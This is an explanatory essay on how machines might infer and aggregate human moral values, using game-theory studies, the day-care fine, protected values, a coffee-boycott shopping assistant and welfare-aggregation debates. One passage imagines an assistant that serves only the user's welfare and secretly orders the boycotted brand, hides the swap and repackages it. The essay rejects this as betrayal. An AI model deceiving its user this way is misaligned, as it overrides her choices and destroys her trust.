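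The median κ was 0.10 and the mean 0.13. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted people into three types, each type had a κ between 0.09 and 0.15 and disliked being ahead, being behind, or both. No type was purely selfish. Adding either κ or reciprocity improved the model's fit, and adding both improved it about twice as much, which suggests that they capture different motives.

The size of κ is less certain. These figures exclude 24 subjects with implausibly large estimates and are based on the assumption that people value a gamble at its average payoff. If people instead dislike risk as economists often assume, the estimate for the whole group doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. Cooperating with a known defector in the earlier example requires a κ above one third, so even 0.20 would be too low. Kantian concern is widespread among these subjects, but usually too weak to decide a choice on its own.

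Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave the same 18 games to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. In the prisoner's dilemmas it cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Yet its estimated κ was only 0.05, and the estimation attributed the cooperation mostly to a strong dislike of being ahead. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been following a fixed rule of cooperating whenever possible. If so, it received a low score for rule-based morality even though it kept to its rule more strictly than people do. A high κ indicates sensitivity to what would happen if everyone did the same, and an agent can follow many rules, such as never lying, without considering that.

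Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to prisoner's dilemmas, one with selfish preferences and the other with Kantian preferences (κ = 0.5). Describing the preferences in the instructions had not produced consistent behaviour. After training, each version played all three kinds of game more in line with its assigned preferences. The training also affected other kinds of choices. Both versions approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but the selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the Kantian version did not. In a simulated market with two sellers, the Kantian version set lower prices than the selfish one.

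This shows that developers can give a language model Kantian preferences with a fairly small set of examples. Because the researchers wrote the formula and chose κ themselves, the result does not show that a machine can learn such preferences from people.

### When the label changes the choice

The formula also assumes that people work out for themselves which act is right. In 2018, Valerio Capraro and David Rand tested whether people pursue certain outcomes or do whatever they think is right. Their subjects chose between an option that gave everyone the same amount and one that gave people more in total but divided it unequally. Some subjects saw labels that presented the equal option as the moral one, while others saw labels that presented the option with the larger total as the moral one. The same subjects also played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma.

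People who chose the option with the moral label were more generous in the other games, whether that option was the equal one or the one with the larger total. If their generosity came from caring about equality, those who chose the equal option would have been more generous under both sets of labels. Capraro and Rand conclude that a general wish to do the right thing drives much of this generosity, more than a preference for equal or efficient outcomes. A learner that knew only the payoffs would infer a preference for equality under one set of labels and for efficiency under the other.

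Subjects may also have read the labels as hints about what the experimenters wanted, and people eager to please could well be more generous in every game. This makes the wish to be moral harder to separate from the wish to look good, though it does not make the outcome-based explanation fit the results.

### A fine at the day-care centre

An obligation can also weaken when somebody puts a price on it. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine some weeks later, lateness stayed at about the new level.

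A learner might estimate from parking charges and bus fares how strongly these parents respond to prices, and treat that sensitivity as fixed. Suppose parents are late 10% of the time without a fine, and each dollar of cost lowers the value of being late by 0.2, with β = 1. The Boltzmann formula then predicts that a $3 fine reduces lateness to just under 6%. If lateness instead doubles to 20%, the learner can fit the new data only by changing the price effect to about +0.27 per dollar, which would mean that parents like paying. It would then predict that a $10 fine makes parents late 62% of the time, and that abolishing the fine returns lateness to 10%.

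In a better model, parents feel an obligation to be on time, and the fine replaces it. To fit the same figures, the obligation must have deterred parents as much as a fine of about $7 would. Replacing it with a $3 fine therefore weakens the deterrent, while a fine well above $7 would make parents more punctual than they were before. But if the obligation had disappeared permanently, lateness should have risen again when the fine ended, to about 31% in this example, and at the real centres it did not. Perhaps some of the obligation returned, or perhaps the fine was too small to deter anyone.

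Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a non-moral explanation. Parents may have feared that a centre would do something drastic about persistent lateness, such as expelling the child, and then learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. They would still know this after the fine ended. A learner could distinguish the two explanations by telling parents in advance what the centre would do in the worst case.

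A fixed κ does not explain the result either. In Alger and Weibull's theory, charging people for doing the wrong thing changes their behaviour in an easily predictable way but does not change their degree of morality. That claim is about what evolution favours over generations, so a change in parents' attitudes over a few weeks does not refute it. A machine that predicts how people will respond to a new charge must still account for whether they see it as a penalty for breaking a rule or as the price of a service.

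### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say that no payment would make them break certain rules, such as those against selling a child or betraying a friend. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called such commitments protected values in 1997. People who hold them often regard the amount of harm as irrelevant, so they consider destroying one species as wrong as destroying several. They also tend to care about their own part in the harm and to get angry when someone suggests a trade.

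A reward function with finite weights can reproduce this refusal perfectly within the range of offers a learner has seen. Suppose a woman turns down 20 offers of up to $1,000 to reveal a friend's secret. If a learner assigns loyalty a value of W dollars and sets β at 0.01 per dollar, it predicts that she accepts an offer of x dollars with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01 × (x − W)))

With W = $2,000, the chance that she accepts $1,000 is less than one in 20,000. The 20 refusals are then practically certain, as they would be if she followed an absolute rule. But if she were offered $5,000, she would almost certainly betray her friend under the finite weight and refuse under the absolute rule. More offers below $1,000 would not distinguish the two, and a method that favours smaller weights would choose the finite weight.

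Making W infinite creates a different problem. Almost everything people do carries a small risk of a terrible outcome. If a man gave infinite weight to avoiding anyone's death, the slight risk of killing a pedestrian would keep him from driving to work, however much he needed the job. Someone who refuses to kill for money but drives every day is consistent, because his rule forbids the act of deliberate killing and does not require him to minimise the chance of a death. To represent this rule, the reward function needs a feature for the act and what he intends by it.

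People may also overstate how absolute their values are. As the price-list experiment showed, naming a very high price can be an easy way to look good. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who claimed protected values often accepted a trade when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. A learner should therefore treat "at no price" as evidence of a very high, possibly infinite, price, and should be unsure what the person would do outside the range of offers they have faced.

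### Learning what people will not do

Another approach is to learn which acts are off limits, called constraints, instead of giving those acts a negative reward. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry proposed such a method for inverse reinforcement learning in 2020. The learner starts with a known goal and predicts how someone with only that goal would behave. It then finds predicted acts that are missing from the observed behaviour and adds the constraint that best explains their absence.

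Suppose a courier wants to deliver parcels quickly and could save time by cutting through a private garden. If the learner expects him to take the shortcut with probability p when no constraint forbids it, each trip around the garden is 1 / (1 − p) times as likely with the constraint as without it. With p = 70%, ten such trips favour the constraint by a factor of about 170,000. If the shortcut saves hardly any time and p is therefore 5%, the factor is only 1.7. As with the boycott, the evidence comes from occasions when the person had a reason to break the rule.

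A learned constraint can carry over to new goals better than a penalty does. If the courier later has to deliver urgent medicine, a fixed penalty for entering the garden might no longer outweigh the time saved, but a constraint would still rule it out. This is an advantage if he regards the garden as off limits, but a mistake if he was only being considerate.

The method also depends on the starting goal. If that goal leaves out the mud on the garden path, the learner may mistake the courier's dislike of mud for respect for property. The learner will also miss any rule that the courier has never been tempted to break. A strict constraint gives every violation a probability of zero, so if the courier once runs through the garden to help a man who has collapsed, the learner has to discard the rule, treat the rescue as an error or add an exception for emergencies. Human duties often conflict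 in this way, and a list of prohibitions does not show which duty takes priority.

### The case against preferences

Difficulties with rules have led some researchers to question whether machines should represent values as preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats people as maximising a reward or utility function and aims to build AI systems that satisfy the resulting preferences. They make three main objections to this approach as a description of people.

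A standard reward function scores the current situation and action. But whether handing over $20 keeps a promise depends on what the person said last week, so the description of the situation has to include that history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to alternatives such as reward machines, which track facts like "a promise is outstanding" and change the reward accordingly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second objection is that a single number makes every pair of options comparable. But sometimes a person can't say that either option is better or that the two are equally good. They give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom.

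The third objection is that a preference, like Hausman's overall ranking, leaves out the person's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether they do so out of ambition or because of social pressure.

### Working from one value to another

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a way to recover some of the reasons behind people's preferences. A machine can never observe how people feel about most things that could happen. But people value many things as means to other things, so a machine that knows some of a person's values can infer more. For example, he would confidently predict that a stranger does not want a scorpion in her bedroom, although he has never seen her near one, because she presumably values her health.

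In his proposal, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Take his example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination, and add some invented numbers. She dislikes the injection itself (−1), and having the flu would be worth −100. She believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth

−1 + 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 5

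A learner that records only a reward of 5 for being vaccinated would predict that she still wants the injection after learning that she is immune. A learner that models her reason for wanting it would then value the injection at −1 and predict that she stays at home. It would also predict that she avoids a colleague who has the flu, even though its data include no example of her doing so.

Inferring values from an act's effects works for the shopper who boycotts a brand to change the firm, because her refusal is a means to an end. It works less well for rule-based motives. Someone who keeps a promise because she made it does not keep it for its effects, so a machine cannot find her reason by tracing them. The machine would also have to represent other links between values, such as "this act counts as a betrayal".

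Edelman and colleagues want models that include such links. They call these thick models of value, borrowing a philosophical term for concepts like honesty or cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. Such a model would limit what can count as a value, so that a machine could separate values from habits, fashions and addictions. It would also record how one value supports another, such as when someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

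Zhi-Xuan and colleagues outline how reasons could lead to choices. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as price, quality and how the seller treats its workers. She then combines these judgements where possible, perhaps by ruling out abusive sellers and comparing the rest on price, and finally decides. A learner that worked backwards through these steps could predict that the shopper will return to her old brand after the firm reforms.

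### Would a richer reward function be enough?

A defender of reward functions can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the learner only needs better features. It could add features for outstanding promises and for betrayal, and a very large penalty for acts the person will not consider. The Kantian formula supports this reply because it expresses a fairly sophisticated moral idea as a single number.

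Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in treating values as features but think it is not enough. A sensor cannot record features such as "helpful" or "acceptable if everyone did it". To judge whether an act is helpful, a machine has to work out what the other person is trying to do. Similarly, the feature in the Kantian formula is the payoff in a situation that may never occur.

The reply is largely right about what reward functions can represent. But, as with the guest and the last apple, someone has to restrict the features before the function can predict anything. Those restrictions have to come from an account of what people value and why, which is what the critics are asking for. The critics face the same problem, since a model with separate steps for evaluating and combining has more parts to infer from the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not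 reveal enough about the concepts behind them, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about the meanings of moral words.

Options that a person cannot compare are harder for the defender to accommodate. Suppose the woman choosing between two countries is torn, and an extra $100 a year in the richer one would leave her still torn. If the two had been equally good before, the extra money should have made the richer one better. If she chooses each country about half the time, with or without the $100, a Boltzmann learner will infer that she values them equally and places little value on money. The defender can reply that one country is better by her own standards and she doesn't yet know which. An analyst could offer her more time to decide for a small fee. She would have no reason to pay if she were indifferent. But she might pay if she were uncertain or if she could not compare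 the two, so her choice would not settle the dispute.

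## What a machine should do with the moral values it has learned

A machine can use a learned reward to predict what a person will do, to imitate them, to act on their behalf, or to weigh their interests against other people's. These uses need different information, so a mistake about why someone gives money away may be harmless in one use and serious in another. The table shows what can happen when a machine treats a moral act as noise, a taste or an error.

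| Use | Treated as noise | Treated as a taste | Treated as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the person | Poor predictions from the start | Good predictions until circumstances change | Good predictions if the machine expects the "error" to recur |
| Imitating the person | No harm if the machine copies actions directly | No harm until circumstances change | The machine leaves the act out if it copies only "correct" behaviour |
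| Acting for the person | The machine ignores the value | The machine serves the value in the wrong way | The machine works against the value |
| Adding up interests | The concern for others goes uncounted | The concern counts as the person's own benefit | The concern goes uncounted |

A machine that acts for someone needs to know their reasons, because it will face choices they have never had to make. If it is adding up people's interests, it also needs each person's own reward, r, separate from their concern for others.

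### A shopping assistant and a boycott

Suppose an online assistant orders coffee for the shopper who gave up brand A because its manufacturer abuses its workers. Brand A costs $4, and her new brand, B, costs $5. A's manufacturer also sells brand C for $4, though few people know that the same company makes it, and C tastes as good as B.

If the assistant treats the boycott as a change of taste, it concludes that she no longer likes A's flavour and orders C. She saves a dollar, but her money goes to the firm she is trying to avoid. If it treats the boycott as an error, it goes back to ordering A, because nothing is wrong with the coffee. If it recognises the boycott as a commitment, it orders B, which costs her about $50 a year if she buys coffee every week. On price and flavour alone, the first two orders are better than the third.

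The assistant can often avoid the mistake by asking. Suppose avoiding the firm is worth $3 to her if she seeks influence or is committed, which the earlier calculation made 51% likely after ten purchases of B. It is worth nothing if her taste has changed (26%) or she cares about her image (23%), since her friends would not recognise C. Compared with ordering B, ordering C then changes her effective reward by an average of

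0.49 × 1 − 0.51 × 2 = −$0.53

If the assistant first asks whether she objects to C, which takes 5 cents' worth of her time, it can order C if she doesn't mind and avoid it if she does. Asking is worth 0.49 × 1 − 0.05, or 44 cents. If she cares about her image, she may claim to object because the question makes her feel watched. Asking is then worth 21 cents, still more than guessing.

### Her welfare, her choices or her considered values

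Suppose she answers that she is committed to the boycott. Her motive is now clear, but the assistant's designers still have to decide what the assistant should serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values.

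An assistant that served her interests would not help her harm herself. Gabriel points out that people largely agree on the main parts of a good life, such as health, security and relationships, but disagree about which goals are rational. But if the boycott does nothing for her welfare, this assistant would order A. If finding out would upset her, the assistant would also have a reason to hide what it had done. It could even pour A into B's packaging, so that she got both the saving and the satisfaction of believing she was boycotting the firm. An assistant that looked only at her welfare would betray her, because she wants to avoid the firm, not just to believe that she is avoiding it.

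Following her choices would prevent this, and the assistant could learn them from data it already has. Gabriel lists several objections. Behaviour says little about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. People choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction. They may also want to control how others live, or to see others suffer. People who have always had little may learn to want little, so a machine that satisfied their preferences would help keep them deprived. A simpler problem in the coffee example is that her purchases of B do not show what she thinks of C.

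An assistant could instead serve the preferences she would have if she knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, calls these a person's true preferences, as opposed to the manifest preferences their behaviour shows. If the newspaper has withdrawn its report about the factory, the assistant should tell her, because she would probably want to buy A again. Harsanyi thinks we can call a want irrational only if it conflicts with the person's own deeper preferences. The assistant may therefore correct her beliefs about the factory but may not call the boycott a mistake just because it costs her money.

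Better information does not remove every objectionable preference, since a well-informed person can still be cruel. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, which can combine respect for what the user wants with limits on what the machine may do to others. Principles can also cover animals, future people and the natural world. But people can be wrong about what they ought to do, so a machine cannot find the right principles just by studying their choices. Somebody has to decide which principles to use and who may choose them.

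Recent critics argue that much research skips this decision. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. These figures may not describe the whole field, because the team found the papers through citations of four influential works on training AI systems with human feedback, which probably favoured papers that focus on preferences. The people classifying the papers also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether a paper defined values, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

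Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, emphasises that people's actions may not match their values, because circumstances constrain them or they are giving up one value for another. A shopper who cannot afford the extra dollar may buy A and still think it wrong. Li suggests recording the reasons for a preference with it. If the record were "avoids this manufacturer while it abuses its workers", the assistant would know to refuse C.

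When only a dollar's worth of coffee is at stake, the case for doing as she asks is strong. The assistant can tell her what the boycott costs each year and leave the decision to her. The case weakens as she stands to lose more. If the same firm made her asthma inhaler, the assistant still should not swap the labels, but a good one would check that she understood the danger and look for another supplier before it stopped ordering the inhaler.

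### How the better-loved person wins

New problems arise when a machine serves several people. Suppose it has one free hour and can help either Anna or Ben, who would each gain 1. Carla gains nothing for herself either way, but she cares about Anna with a weight of 0.5. Adding up everybody's effective rewards gives

help Anna: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and help Ben: 1

The machine helps Anna because Carla is fond of her. If it added up people's own rewards instead of their effective rewards, helping Anna and helping Ben would tie. In general, the sum of effective rewards counts each person's own reward 1 + W times, where W is the total weight that other people put on it. With ten friends like Carla, Anna's own reward would count six times as much as Ben's.

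This way of adding also works against generous people. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell writes a person's overall utility as their own well-being plus a "caring" coefficient times somebody else's. If Alice cares about Bob with a weight of 0.5 and Bob does not care about Alice, the sum of their utilities is

(own reward of Alice) + 1.5 × (own reward of Bob)

A machine that maximised this sum would spend its free hour on Bob. It would not penalise him for being selfish or give Alice priority for being generous.

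Whether the extra half point for Anna is double counting depends partly on what it represents. If Carla feels happier when Anna does well, her happiness is a benefit to a third person. If she feels no different, the half point represents no additional benefit to anyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others that does not affect one's own welfare. Under this rule, if 0.3 of Carla's weight is sympathy and 0.2 is commitment, helping Anna would count as 1.3, so Anna would still take priority because she is liked. To apply the rule, a machine would also have to separate sympathy from commitment, which it can't do from choices alone.

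Envy reverses the result. If Carla's weight on Anna is −0.5, helping Anna counts as 0.5 and helping Ben as 1. With three people like Carla, the total for helping Anna is −0.5, so the machine ranks wasting the hour above helping her.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's disturbing version of this, in which a prejudiced majority dislikes the mere presence of a small minority. Even if each prejudiced person puts a weight of only −0.01 on a minority member's own reward, just over a hundred of them would make that member's gain count as a loss. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that real prejudice is never strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that a large number of prejudiced people can make up for the weakness of each person's prejudice. He adds that even prejudice too weak to outweigh great suffering could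 change the outcome of close decisions about segregation or immigration.

### Leaving out ill will

Harsanyi's solution is to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He bases utilitarian ethics on general goodwill towards other people. On his view, no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but their spite does not count towards the sum. Anna would then count as 1 however many people envied her.

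Russell quotes this argument with approval and thinks that designers may cautiously build such an exclusion into their machines. He finds pride and envy harder to deal with than sadism, because so many people judge their own lives by comparison. Suppose Alice loses 0.2 for every unit by which Bob is ahead of her. With w for each person's own well-being, her utility is

w(Alice) − 0.2 × (w(Bob) − w(Alice)) = 1.2 × w(Alice) − 0.2 × w(Bob)

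Bob's well-being now has a negative weight, as it would if Alice wished him harm. An exclusion based only on the sign of the weight would treat envy and malice alike.

Harsanyi's exclusion would also remove some reasonable complaints. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 has a negative altruism weight in the linear model, although she may be angry at a greedy offer. If a machine bargaining for her set every negative weight to zero, it would accept the $2. The exclusion therefore depends on people's motives, and without information about them, a machine could disregard someone who is only asking for fair treatment.

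Excluding ill will also leaves favouritism untouched. Carla's fondness for Anna is not antisocial, so Anna still counts as 1.5.

### Leaving out every preference about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider exclusion, under which utilitarians would count only personal preferences. As Chang explains, Dworkin separated these, which concern what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, an external one. Under Dworkin's rule, Anna and Ben would tie, whether Carla loved Anna or envied her. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, called this kind of exclusion "laundering preferences".

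Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's success then depends on how others feel about them as well as on competing claims to the same goods. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out part of what people want is undercounting and fails to treat those who care about others as equals. Chang thinks the charge of double counting is circular, since the preference counts twice only if we have already decided that it should not count at all.

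Dworkin also argued that utilitarianism would contradict itself by working to satisfy the Nazi's preference. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so it must reject the belief behind that preference, which is that Jews' preferences deserve less. Chang finds no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a belief false and still count the disappointment of those who hold it. But that utilitarian's policies would then depend partly on how popular the views he rejects are. Dworkin's argument also doesn't cover Carla, who has no theory that Anna deserves more and simply likes her. Chang would exclude Carla's preference too, arguing that an impartial observer would not let one person's partiality decide what another receives. Harsanyi later accepted the exclusion of all external preferences.

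The wide exclusion has an awkward consequence for people who apply moral views to their own lives. Chang describes an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more, and environmentalists who spend time recycling. Dworkin said that a preference for having less so that others can have more depends on an external preference and should not count. A planner who followed this rule would be applying the "error" reading of moral behaviour to public policy. The planner would see the ascetic's modest life as a distortion and would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more.

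Chang avoids this result by counting a person's moral views about how she wants to live and excluding her views about how others should live or what they should receive. He counts the recycler's wish to recycle, but not her wish that her neighbours recycle.

### The same problem in cost–benefit analysis

Economists face the problem of double counting when they assess whether a public project is worth its cost. Suppose a street lamp costs $100 and is worth $40 to Anna and $50 to Ben for their own use. The total is $90, so they should not build it. Now suppose each also cares about the other's welfare, giving it half the weight of their own. If they are asked in a survey what the lamp is worth to them, assuming the other pays nothing, Anna says 40 + 25 = $65 and Ben says 50 + 20 = $70. The total is now $135, so the lamp seems well worth building.

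If they build it and split the bill, Anna loses $10 and Ben breaks even. Ben is also worse off by his own standards, because he cares about Anna's loss. However they split the bill, their own gains add up to −10, so their effective gains add up to −15 and at least one of them must lose. The survey went wrong because it counted Anna's concern for Ben's benefit but not her concern for his share of the cost.

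In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2006) argues for adding up private valuations when people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. Economists call such concern pure altruism. Paul Milgrom made a related argument in 1993 when he critiqued surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods.

The result changes if people care whether others have a particular good. Suppose Anna wants Ben to have light at night even if he would rather spend his money on something else. His having it is worth $25 to her, and she does not mind how much of the bill he pays. The total benefit is now 40 + 50 + 25 = $115. If Anna pays $58 and Ben pays $42, she gains $7 and he gains $8, so an analyst who left out the $25 would reject a project that both of them want. Michael Jones-Lee found that when concern for others focuses on their safety, the right figure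 lies between the sum of private values and the larger sum that includes all concern for others.

A machine that adds up people's interests therefore needs to know what their concern is about, as well as how strong it is. A single λ for each person does not contain this information.

### One objector in an office of ten

A boycotter may object to a wrong even if she doesn't think anyone's welfare depends on her. Suppose a machine orders coffee for an office of ten. Brand A would save each of them 40 cents a week, or $4 in total. One employee thinks it is wrong to buy from A's manufacturer, although a long contract means the office's order cannot affect the workers. She would pay $5 a week to keep the office from buying A. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the office's order and to the coffee the machine buys for her alone.

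| Rule | Office order | Her own coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all effective rewards | B, because 4 − 5 = −1 | B |
| Leave out ill will only | B, unless the machine mistakes her objection for hostility to the firm's owners | B |
| Ignore concern that does not affect her welfare (Ng) | A, unless the order distresses her by more than $4 | A, unless buying it distresses her by more than 40 cents |
| Leave out every preference about others (Dworkin) | A | A, if her refusal depends on a view about how firms should treat others |
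| Keep moral views about her own life (Chang) | A | B |

Harsanyi's full theory would also choose A for the office. According to Chang, Harsanyi originally built social utility from personal preferences, including affection for family and friends, and left out moral preferences. The theory would therefore have counted Carla's fondness for Anna but not the employee's objection to abuse.

A machine that adds up all effective rewards gives weight to the objection, but for the wrong reason. It treats the $5 as a loss she would suffer, like a bad smell in the kitchen. If she would pay only $3, the machine would order A and might offer her $3 of the savings as compensation. She could reasonably take this as a bribe, since the payment does nothing about the wrong. The underlying mistake, which Salonia (2024) identifies in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, is to infer preferences about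 consequences from an act done for other reasons.

Chang's rule works better than the others for her own coffee. It respects her refusal without letting her decide what nine colleagues drink. But the line between her life and theirs is unclear, because she belongs to the office and may think its coffee order makes her complicit.

His rule also needs an exception when everybody agrees. Suppose all ten employees object to the firm, and each would give up the 40 cents to avoid it. If the machine excludes their views about the office's order, it buys A, which none of them wants. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which says that one option is better than another if everyone prefers it. Chang would give that principle priority, so that exclusions apply only when people's preferences conflict. The machine would then order B. But if just one colleague preferred the cheaper coffee, the exclusion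 would apply again, and the machine would order A against the wishes of the other nine.

### Debating a moral view instead of pricing it

The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejects putting moral views into such a sum at all. In his work on environmental policy in the 1980s, he distinguished what people want as consumers from what they judge right as citizens. He described asking his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there, and few wanted to hike through the wilderness, yet they overwhelmingly thought the government should not allow the resort.

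Sagoff calls it a category mistake to weigh the students' enjoyment of skiing against what they would pay to protect the valley, as an economist might. The judgement that the resort is wrong is a claim about what the community should do, and others can test it by asking for reasons. How much the students would pay to get their way is not evidence that they are right, just as nobody settles a dispute in mathematics by asking what each side would pay to win.

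This describes the boycotter's objection better than any of the sums do. She is telling her colleagues that they have a reason not to buy A, whether or not they share her feelings. A machine designed on this view would pass her objection and the facts about the factory on to the staff and follow the policy they chose, rather than convert the objection into $5 or delete it. Some of the nine might change their minds, which no method of adding up their existing preferences allows for.

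Debate also has drawbacks. Confident speakers have an advantage, and people who cannot take part, such as the factory's workers, may go unheard. A group that argues at length may still disagree, and the machine has to order something in the meantime. The staff could settle a rule for the coffee in one meeting, but a machine that serves millions of people cannot wait for them all to agree about morality. Gabriel argues that it doesn't have to, because the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to establish which of those beliefs is true.
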